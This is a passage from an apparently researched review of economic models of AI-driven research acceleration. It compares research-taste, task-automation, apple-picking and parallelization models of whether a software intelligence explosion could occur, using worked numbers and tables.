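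The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in these debates, objected to this way of arguing. New theories are easy to invent, so Hanson thinks forecasts about unfamiliar situations should rely on theories that have already worked in familiar ones. He extrapolated from earlier jumps in growth, such as those that followed farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every one to twelve months. Yudkowsky considers such estimates too precise and likely to be too low, but concedes that his own model yields only vague, qualitative predictions.

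### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these growth assumptions lack support. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require growth to accelerate over a very long range. Thorstad considers such growth so unusual that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

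Most evidence suggests that returns to research fall over time. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad sees no reason for AI systems doing research to escape this pattern, because running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents". He allows one partial exception, because human researchers struggle to master a growing body of knowledge and AI systems would find this easier.

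Thorstad also separates the amount of research input from what each unit of input achieves. More intelligent AI may supply more input, but each unit still achieves less as the field advances. This is the distinction between η and β, and it does not rule out an explosion. Diminishing returns stop acceleration only if β is larger than λη, and the examples of drugs and crops show only that β is above zero. For Moore's Law, Thorstad's main example from computing, β is only 0.2. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in productivity would compound over many rounds of self-improvement. With a β of 0.2, a unit of research achieves one sixteenth as much after 20 doublings. But if research labour also doubled each time, there would be a million times as much of it.

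His argument about intelligence is more damaging, because it implies a low η. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad also cites a study in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This result depends partly on the choice of scale. In chess, each additional 400 points of Elo rating multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The feedback loop depends on how much faster a system can do research, which neither scale measures. If that gain is small, progress could slow even with a modest β.

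Yudkowsky's paper includes a counterexample to the claim that a problem's difficulty doesn't depend on who or what is solving it. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times because every intermediate form must be useful, whereas engineers find wheels easy because they can imagine the complete design. Difficulty therefore depends partly on how the solver works, so a β measured on people might be wrong for AI. The example does not show that AI systems differ from human researchers as much as engineers differ from evolution, or that difficulty would keep falling as AI systems improved.

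Thorstad would ask for evidence that any advantage lasts. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small gains in ability produce large gains in what people can design, using the contrast between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person as his example. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out. He accepts that returns can stay constant or even rise in a young field. His argument is therefore strong against an explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against a rise in returns over the next few doublings.

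### How research taste enters the AI Futures Model

Most takeoff models cannot test Yudkowsky's argument because they do not distinguish better researchers from more researchers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for example, uses the standard law of motion, and in it AI speeds up research only by taking over tasks from people. Davidson and Houlden count capability gains but convert them into extra copies.

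The AI Futures Model gives researcher quality its own term. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). They expect that improvements in research taste would drive any software intelligence explosion. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In this report's notation, the law of motion becomes:

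(dA/dt)/A = T · X · A^(−β)

T is research taste, measured as the value of an average experiment relative to one chosen by a median human researcher. X is the rate at which a company runs experiments, which depends on coding labour and computing power.

Coding labour and computing power both have diminishing returns. By default, the model counts a doubling of coding labour as a 41% increase and a doubling of computing power as a 57% increase, before combining them. Research taste isn't discounted this way, so doubling it doubles the rate of progress.

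The model bases its scale for research taste on differences between people. It assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. That researcher is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation raises taste by about 53%. The model continues this pattern beyond the human range, with an upper limit on taste that has little effect at first.

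AI research taste grows with effective compute. The taste exponent, m, is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Lifland's central value is 0.248, so ten times as much effective compute makes taste about 1.8 times as good. Moving from the median researcher's taste to that of the 99.9th percentile would take about 200 times as much effective compute. The estimate is based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures, because there was no long record of AI research taste itself. Researchers have since begun to measure AI research taste directly.

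Better AI research taste has little effect at first, because AI systems replace only the people whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average of everyone left. Once AI taste surpasses that of the best researchers, every experiment benefits from further improvement in it.

β has its usual meaning in this model, and Lifland's central value is 0.315. The authors call their estimate of diminishing returns fairly aggressive, meaning favourable to fast progress, but their announcement does not give the data behind it. It is lower than the 0.48 that Erdil and colleagues found for chess. With this β, doubling coding labour and computing power together would double software between 1.6 and 2.1 times, so r for the two inputs combined is well above 1. On fixed hardware, though, only the labour can double, so progress may still slow down.

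An earlier model by the same group, published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, set β to zero in its forecast of when AI would automate coding. The group had not noticed this assumption. It later corrected the mistake and lowered its estimate of how much early AI systems speed up research. Together, these changes moved the forecast date about two years later.

### When better taste outruns diminishing returns

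Suppose AI does all the research, and neither coding nor computing power improves further. Effective compute then rises only through software, so taste is proportional to A^m. Substituting this into the law of motion gives a software growth rate proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is larger than β. The authors call this a taste-only singularity.

With the central values, m − β is −0.067, so each doubling of software takes about 5% longer than the one before. Taste doubles once for every four doublings of software. The authors therefore express the result as the ratio between one doubling time of taste and the next:

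ratio = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

Each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. The table shows how this changes with m when β stays at 0.315.

| Taste exponent (m) | Increase in taste from ten times the effective compute | Each doubling time of taste relative to the one before | Fifth doubling time relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.4 times | 2.1 | 21 |
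| 0.248 (central value) | 1.8 times | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.315 | 2.1 times | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 4.5 times | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The central case is close to the threshold. Progress would accelerate if m were 27% higher or β were 21% lower. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

In this model, better taste increases effective research labour but does not change β or the difficulty curve, so m plays the same part as λη in the acceleration exponent, λη − β. The returns to research effort, r, stay the same even when a taste-only singularity occurs.

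However, better researchers and easier-to-find ideas can look identical in data. An economist who counted experiments but ignored their quality would see software growth slow by only 5% with each doubling, and would conclude that β was 0.067 instead of 0.315. Ideas would seem to have suddenly become easier to find, when only the researchers had improved. Repeated trials with human teams of constant skill could distinguish the two effects.

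The model also can't represent the possibility that each discovery makes the next one easier for everyone, though it does include Yudkowsky's point that researchers may improve. The authors note that their ratio cannot fall below 0.5, which is the value the formula gives when β is zero. A lower ratio would need a negative β.

### How taste changes the length of takeoff

Lifland ran the model many times with different inputs. Each doubling of taste took less time than the one before in 38% of the simulations, and less than 0.7 times as long in 17%. The ratio had been about 0.7 in the central case of the *AI 2027* model. The authors attribute most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves.

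The AI Futures Model measures takeoff from the point when AI can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that, at almost all cognitive tasks, surpasses the best people by twice as much as they surpass a median professional. Takeoff lasts about five years in the median simulation, less than three years in 43% of simulations and less than one year in 26%. Corrections in January 2026 made the modeled takeoff slightly slower than first published.

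A reader who discussed the model with its authors reported that the rate at which AI's research taste improves has an especially strong effect on how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff can last more than six and a half years if the best human researchers are only slightly better than typical ones, or if AI has poor taste when it first automates coding. But many simulations reach superintelligence quickly without acceleration through taste, because computing power keeps growing and coding continues to improve.

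Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts, with medians of about two years and one and a half years respectively. Lifland raises the chance of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on hardware and the wider economy. He also thinks companies with abundant AI labour might move to research that needs less computing power.

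These results depend on taste continuing to improve at the same rate far beyond the human range. Under the model's assumptions, a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much value from each experiment, and the same reader had no idea whether this was realistic. The authors surveyed 12 people about differences between human researchers. The answers implied that one standard deviation of ability adds about as much value near the top of the human range as it does on average across the upper half. This is close to the comparison Davidson had suggested, and it gives no sign that steps in ability become more valuable. But the survey was tiny and collected opinions instead of measuring results.

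Another reader objected that researchers develop taste by learning from experiments which ideas tend to work, so it is not a general ability that grows automatically with effective compute. This knowledge becomes outdated as the field moves on, and reading every textbook would improve taste only once. If this is right, a shortage of computing power would slow research in two ways, because a company would run fewer experiments and its AI systems would learn less about choosing them. A model that ties taste to effective compute alone could then overestimate how quickly taste improves on fixed hardware.

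### Why past diminishing returns should hold for AI research

One reader asked the authors what data they had used to estimate β, and why past rates of diminishing returns should apply now that AI assists research. Nobody answered in the discussion that followed.

One possible reply, based on the model's structure, is that β can keep describing the difficulty of the problem. AI assistance changes the quality and number of experiments, and the model counts both separately from β. Thorstad also takes this position. But it holds only if AI and human researchers find the same problems difficult, and the example of the wheel gives reason to doubt that.

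It also requires an estimate of β that accounts for past improvements in taste. Suppose software doubled twice a year while the number of experiments doubled 0.63 times a year. β would be 0.315 if taste was constant, but 0.35 if human researchers' taste was also improving by 5% a year. In that case, a forecaster who used 0.315 and then added gains in AI taste would overestimate the chance of acceleration.

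In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one participant cited a 2013 study that bears on whether past returns were constant. Across 62 technologies, costs fell by a roughly constant proportion each time cumulative production doubled. This rule fitted the data slightly better than a constant rate of improvement over time. The finding supports constant returns as a starting assumption, although production is not the same as research effort.

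Chips may be an exception. Another participant plotted chip progress up to 2010 against cumulative investment, and later doublings of investment seemed to bring more doublings of performance than earlier ones. One suggested explanation was that engineers use computers to design chips, so better chips help them design the next ones. That would make chips a useful precedent for AI, but the effect would come from better research tools and would not require β to fall. The analysis was also quick and informal, and advances in other industries could have produced the same pattern.

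## Models in which AI takes over research tasks one by one

The AI Futures Model rates AI researchers by the value of the experiments they choose. Other models divide research into tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and focus on which of these AI can do at all. Each task depends on the others, so a team that writes code a thousand times as fast still makes no progress without an idea worth testing. In these models, capability matters because it lets AI take over more tasks.

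### How the remaining human tasks limit progress

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how much AI could speed up research at a given moment. (The standard law of motion comes from a different economist, Charles Jones.) The speedup depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well more output on one task makes up for less on another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output on some tasks can raise total progress without limit. If σ is below 1, the remaining tasks cap total progress.

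Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending. Even if machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. This ceiling is 1/(2/3)², where 2/3 is the share of spending that goes to people. If AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, that share would fall to a half and the ceiling would rise to 4. If it took over nine tenths of them, the ceiling would be 225.

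A σ of about 0.5 has some empirical support. An earlier study that Benjamin Jones co-wrote estimated roughly this value for the typical scientific or technical field, although it looked at how the contributions of different people combine, not those of people and machines. Everyday experience also suggests that σ is low. In a minute, a computer can invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime to invert by hand, but progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

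Benjamin Jones describes AI as shifting the returns to research and development, because each dollar buys more progress. In the standard law, this is a level effect that leaves r unchanged. AI in his model speeds up the search for ideas, but it does not affect the separate exponent, equivalent to β, that determines whether progress opens up new ideas or uses them up.

### Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion

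Tadepalli puts the ceiling into the feedback loop. Dividing research into tasks answers the objection that no number of novices can replace one outstanding researcher, because extra copies of a weak AI system add nothing to tasks that none of them can do. The model has three equations:

(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

X = c · A^η

H = A^(−μ)

The first equation is the standard law of motion, with research output, R, in place of research effort. X is the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of hardware can supply, measured in equivalent human researchers. H is the share of research tasks that only people can do. The capability exponent, μ, is the number of times this share halves for each doubling of software. With μ = 0.5, software has to double twice to halve the share. The share keeps shrinking as software improves but never reaches zero.

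AI labour and L human researchers combine to produce R. When σ = 0.5, the formula is:

1/R = (1 − H)²/X + H²/L

The formula for R applies as long as there is enough AI labour for the tasks that AI can do. Otherwise, people go back to some of those tasks, and R is L + X. The table shows research output for a company with 100 human researchers.

| AI labour (equivalent researchers) | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
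|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 360 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 396 | 5,300 | 9,100 |
| 90,000 | 400 | 9,200 | 84,000 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Efficiency gains alone cannot keep raising output, because some tasks still require humans. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise output above 400. Capability gains alone also stop raising output, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. With AI labour fixed at 900, raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 50% to 90% almost triples output, but a further rise to 99% adds nothing. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because only efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers.

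For any σ below 1, the ceiling on research output is L/H^(1/(1−σ)). As software improves, this ceiling rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)), while AI labour rises in proportion to A^η. In the long run, research output can grow only as fast as the slower of the two. Comparing each with the rate at which ideas get harder to find gives two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability:

r_E = λη/β

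r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

A software intelligence explosion requires both r_E and r_C to be above 1. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, σ is 0.5, η is 1.5 and μ is 0.4. Then r_E is 1.5 and r_C is 0.8. Each doubling of software multiplies AI labour by 2.8 but raises the ceiling on research output by a factor of only 1.7. Research output has to double to keep software growing at the same rate, so growth eventually slows by 13% with each doubling of software, however high η is.

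The smaller of the two returns determines only the long-run behaviour. At first, AI labour may be such a small part of the total that improving it barely raises output. If 100 people work alongside AI labour equivalent to 10 researchers, doubling the AI labour raises output by at most 9%. If the AI labour is equivalent to 900 researchers and AI can do nearly all the tasks, doubling it raises output by 90%. The feedback loop can therefore get much stronger during the transition even though every exponent stays the same.

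### Estimating efficiency returns

Tadepalli estimates r_E by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, a method that Erdil and colleagues recommend only for rough estimates. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates. The last column of the table shows r_E calculated from each estimate alone.

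| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | r_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| The part of training gains that does not depend on scale | 1.09 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |
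| Weighted average | 2.5 times | | 1.07 |

Tadepalli's 95% interval for r_E is 0.45 to 2.52. The first estimate measures the relevant quantity, because the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running them. But its cost figures come from the prices of a small set of models over less than two years.

The low estimate in the table comes from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and found that 2,700-fold of it came from changes that help more in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useful only if training runs keep growing, so that software progress on fixed hardware eventually stops. More hopefully, they also suggest that researchers may have found mostly algorithms of this kind because they expected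 computing power to grow, and would look for others if it stopped.

### Time horizons as a measure of capability

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks and which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains a set of software and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

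Estimating the share of research tasks AI can do from its time horizon requires assuming that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer, and also assuming how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli finds that among METR's tasks of more than four hours, the hours of work in tasks above a given length fall by about 60% when that length doubles. With each doubling of the time horizon, AI would therefore become able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

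Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing on fixed hardware. The baseline for σ is 0.61, the value in GATE. With these figures, r_C is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share to about 40% of its previous size and raises the ceiling on research output 11-fold.

The 95% interval for r_C runs from 0.60 to 8.22, and parts of the estimate are fragile. The 60% figure rests on 15 tasks, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the time horizon would automate only 30% of the remaining work, and r_C would be about 1.4. If tasks also could not substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), r_C would be about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, because they have a clearly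 defined scope and can be scored automatically.

### What the simulations show

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of the simulations, capability returns were in 85%, and both were in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges that the author had to choose.

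Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

These results probably favour an explosion too much, because the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. Counting it as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, would lower r_E from 1.07 to 0.8.

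### Whether returns could rise in Tadepalli's model

Tadepalli assumes that β, η and μ are constant, so neither r_E nor r_C can rise during a simulation. The AI workforce searching the stock of ideas grows and becomes more versatile, but its work never makes the stock easier to search.

The model is still useful for working out which changes would matter. If AI took over tasks twice as fast with each doubling of software, r_C would double from 3.45 to 6.9, but the long-run result would stay the same because efficiency is the tighter limit. A fall in β would have a larger effect because β appears in both formulas. A 20% fall would raise r_E to 1.34 and r_C to 4.3. Widening the range of tasks faster would therefore not be enough to turn a slowdown into an explosion in this model, and capability gains would probably have to make ideas easier to find or AI labour more plentiful.

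Tadepalli's own figures are weak evidence that μ rises. Each doubling of the time horizon automates 30% of the remaining work if the fitted curve starts at tasks of one hour, 40% if it starts at two hours, and 60% if it starts at four. In a separate set of 246 tasks from open-source software developers, the figures are 45%, 58% and 73%. Taken at face value, these results mean that each doubling automates a larger share of the remaining work as AI moves on to longer tasks. But both sets lack very long tasks. METR had few measurements of people working for more than eight hours, and the organisers of the developer study asked for tasks of no more than two hours. Leaving out the longest tasks makes them look rarer than they are, which would produce the same pattern even if μ were constant.

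A weaker form of the objection about novices also applies to Tadepalli's model, which treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. An AI system that chooses experiments brilliantly counts the same as many that choose them adequately. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which is the main possibility in the AI Futures Model.

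### A fixed tree of improvements

Tadepalli's constant exponents imply that tasks pass to AI at a regular pace. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, allow the pace to vary. They treat possible improvements to AI as apples on a tree, and an AI system's ability as the height it can reach. The share of apples still on the tree is:

apples left = P · (h · G + 1 − h)

P is the share of apples that human effort alone would have left, h is the share of all apples within AI's reach, and G is the fraction of those that AI search has missed. Suppose people have already picked half the apples, so that P = 0.5, and AI can reach 40% of all apples, so that h = 0.4. As AI search continues, G falls towards zero and the share of apples left falls from 50% to 30%. Running more copies of the same system brings the share to 30% sooner but cannot reduce it further.

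In this model, each new generation of AI produces a burst of progress that soon runs out. Human researchers then make the same proportion of the remaining discoveries per unit of effort as they would have without AI. The burst is a level effect, meaning a one-time gain, whereas in most takeoff models better AI permanently speeds up research.

Cunningham and Shetty find some support for this in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One new training method that people developed cut the training time by 21%. Two AI-developed improvements that Cunningham and Shetty examined in early 2026 used standard programming techniques, and each cut the time by about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues describe a later METR study of the same contest, in which AI agents made cheap gains at first but almost none after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Both findings concern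 the AI systems of the time, and the model predicts that later systems will achieve more.

One burst can also lead to another, because apples from an AI research tree extend the next AI system's reach. Cunningham and Shetty show that progress without people is self-sustaining if the density of apples just above the current system's reach, multiplied by the extra reach each apple gives the next system, is above 1. If each extra centimetre of reach yields 15 apples and each apple adds 0.08 centimetres, the product is 1.2, so each generation's gain in reach is 20% larger than the last. If the next part of the tree held only 10 apples per centimetre, the product would be 0.8 and the gains would shrink.

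Returns can therefore rise in this model as AI improves, even if people do research the same way as before. They rise if AI reaches a part of the tree with more apples and fall if it reaches a bare part. Nobody has measured how many improvements lie at each height, so the model can't be used to predict which will happen. Cunningham and Shetty expect more apples within AI's reach in work where ideas are cheap to test, such as writing better prompts, than in designing large training runs, where it may take a long and expensive experiment to tell whether a change works.

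In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the tree has a fixed stock of apples, and better AI only gives access to more of them. They note that, in reality, a human discovery can create openings for AI, but they leave this out. In data on research inputs and software progress, reaching a dense part of the tree would look much like the growth of new apples, although a fixed tree must run out eventually. Tadepalli also objects that Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant. Their condition for self-sustaining progress therefore depends only on capability and omits the limit that Tadepalli thinks is most likely to bind.

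### Feedback that changes strength

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links in the feedback loop and allow each strength to change over time, without choosing a particular shape for the stock of ideas. Their calibration has three links: from research effort to software, from software to capability, and from capability back to research effort.

Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For software to keep growing at the same rate, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15%, which is their threshold.

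The evidence is weakest for the link from capability to research effort. Besides using engineers' reports, Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating this link by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of a point of capability relative to running more copies. They put the second number at 15% to 30%, based on older studies. At those values, the loop would sustain its own acceleration only if companies devoted at least half of their research spending to running AI. The actual share is unknown. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not disclose the share itself.

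As companies hand more of their research to AI, each improvement in AI capability helps with a larger share of that research. This could explain why the gain per point appears to be rising.

The feedback can also weaken again. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process twice as efficient raises overall efficiency by a third. Making it infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency, because the other process still uses as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates by itself for a time and then stalls. They also consider an acceleration limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster. AI could then improve rapidly at optimising algorithms while improving less at research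 that depends on judgement and at most other work.

Of these models, theirs assumes the least about whether the stock of ideas grows. In its equations, existing discoveries can make new ones easier to find, and the strength of this effect can change, so β could fall. But the calibration uses a single figure for the return to research, taken from past growth rates, so it cannot distinguish growth in the stock of ideas from a better search for them. Two of the authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

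### Gains that spread between fields

The models discussed so far treat AI research as a single field. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise a 2026 model of the whole economy, in which AI takes over tasks in software research, hardware research and ordinary production. Automation links these fields. Better chips allow more AI workers to run, and those workers can improve software, design further chips or produce goods that pay for more chips.

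Such links can cause acceleration even if each field would slow down on its own. Suppose that doubling software multiplies the absolute amount of software progress per year by 2^0.8. A constant growth rate would require a factor of 2, so the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling. Suppose the same is true of hardware. If doubling either one also multiplies yearly progress in the other by 2^0.25, then doubling both multiplies yearly progress in each by 2^1.05, and the growth rate rises by about 4% each time.

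In the calibrated model, AI needs to take over only 13% of tasks in every sector to make growth explosive, and 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes the most, about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production, because diminishing returns have been much weaker in hardware than elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the explosive phase.

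The 13% figure depends on σ being 1, so that each doubling of AI labour on a few tasks raises total output by the same proportion. With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour on 13% of tasks would raise output by only about a third. Davidson and colleagues say that such bottlenecks are important and would make growth from a fixed level of automation trail off. They also find that AI can offset this by taking over new tasks fast enough, which is Tadepalli's capability condition applied to an economy instead of a research department.

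In this model, automation compensates for diminishing returns by supplying more labour, and progress in one field raises research effort in others. AI searches several fields' stocks of ideas at once, but it does not make any of those stocks grow faster. Davidson and colleagues take the degree of diminishing returns within each field from past data. Much of the effect also depends on producing more and better chips. The low threshold of 13% is therefore evidence about an economy that can expand its hardware, and only weak evidence about a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed.

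## Two limits that remain if returns rise: parallel work and the length of the feedback loop

When AI can do every research task, people no longer hold progress back, but research still takes time. The AI systems doing it have to divide up the work, wait for experiments to finish and combine the results, and a better system can't help develop the next one until it has been built. In the standard law of motion, however, a large enough workforce can produce any amount of progress in any period, and every improvement speeds up research immediately.

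### Why doubling research may not double progress

A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output by repeating the same process. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that research is different, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

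The parallel-work exponent, λ, already allows for some wasted effort, but under the law, every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage. With λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

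Forecasters do extend the law that far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the effect on the whole economy if the number of effective researchers grew fivefold a year for a decade, to almost 10 million times its starting level. With λ fixed at 0.75, productivity rises about 50-fold, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. The paper also suggests a more cautious approach, in which AI researchers take on the easily divided tasks first. Additional researchers then help less and less, until progress has to wait for experiments that can only be run one after another.

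Trammell's model adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. For the robot factory, an accurate simulator of the production line would raise it, because engineers could test many changes at the same time. In the notation of the standard law, the model amounts to:

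(dA/dt)/A = θ · A^(−β) · min(E, P)^λ

E is the research effort available, P is the most that current methods can use, and min(E, P) is the smaller of the two.

Suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so the workforce doubles each time software doubles. Suppose also that each doubling of software multiplies the ceiling by 2^κ (kappa). The table shows what happens when λ = 1 and β = 0.5, which gives r = 2.

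| κ | Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Growth rate after each doubling, at the ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 100% or more | 41% faster | The ceiling makes no difference |
| 0.75 | 68% | 19% faster | A slower explosion |
| 0.5 | 41% | unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.25 | 19% | 16% slower | Growth slows |
| 0 | none | 29% slower | Growth slows |

At the ceiling, growth accelerates only if κ is above 1/r, so higher returns loosen the limit. With an r of 1.25, the ceiling has to rise by more than 74% with each doubling of software, but with an r of 4, a little over 19% is enough. If the ceiling does not rise, growth slows for any positive β. Tadepalli's ceiling on research output has similar effects, but it comes from tasks that only people can do, whereas Trammell's remains even when AI can do every task.

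Trammell believes that the ceiling has usually risen fast enough for a shortage of researchers to be the main constraint. If so, past data show what happens below the ceiling but are little help in locating it. In this model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed hardware, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

### Discoveries that have to come in order

Trammell shows that a company cannot feasibly avoid the ceiling by using more chips to run every possible experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter can take only two values. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

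Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one of them sooner. Researchers have eased this constraint before. They largely replaced recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time, partly because newer designs could make better use of chips working in parallel.

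The adjacent possible creates the same difficulty for discoveries. If one idea becomes possible only after another, no number of researchers can find both at once. A field in which every advance opens several more could therefore have a low β and still progress slowly, because its discoveries form long chains. Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests checking for such chains in the training contest that Cunningham and Shetty examined. Researchers could have found past improvements simultaneously if those improvements work well separately, but probably had to find them in sequence if they work only in combination.

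### Whether more capable AI could raise the ceiling

A higher ceiling on the number of researchers who can usefully work in parallel would appear in research data as a rise in λ. Suppose progress is proportional to the number of researchers up to 1,000, and further researchers add nothing. Expanding a team from 100 to 10,000 then makes research only ten times as fast, so λ averages 0.5 over that range. If better coordination raised the ceiling to 10,000, the same expansion would make research 100 times as fast, and λ would average 1.

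Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling sharply. New copies of an AI system can start with everything the existing copies know, and can share code and experimental records without years of training. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are an early example. But Trammell describes the effect as a large one-time jump, after which raising the ceiling further is a research problem with the same constraints as any other.

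Even a one-time jump could allow a very large explosion. If a company starts with AI labour equal to 1,000 researchers and the jump raises the ceiling to a million, the workforce can double about ten times before reaching it. With r = 2 as in the table, software growth would then be 32 times as fast as at the start. If the ceiling stayed there, growth would slow by 29% with each further doubling and return to its original rate after ten more, by which time software would have improved about a million-fold.

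Copies of one AI system also tend to think alike. Trammell argues that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this lack of variety a severe limitation of today's systems, but expects companies to overcome it eventually by training copies differently and letting them learn from different work, so that AI teams become more varied than human ones.

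Experiments with current systems show that parallel research wastes some effort. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compares one AI-run laboratory with three working in parallel, each producing 40 papers. The three reached performance milestones sooner but duplicated some of each other's work. They cost $280 in total, and the single laboratory cost $92. Three laboratories are too few to show whether the gains from parallel work have a ceiling, let alone whether more capable systems would raise it.

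Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. Researchers could see at what size extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed period matters because a longer one would mix the effects of crowding and of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating the trial with successive generations of AI would directly test whether capability raises λ.

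AI could also get past the ceiling without a higher λ. Trammell notes that AI systems may develop better research taste, and systems that choose better experiments get more done per researcher, even on a crowded team. The ceiling therefore limits an explosion driven by the number of researchers more than one driven by their talent, although talented researchers still have to wait for their experiments.

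### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

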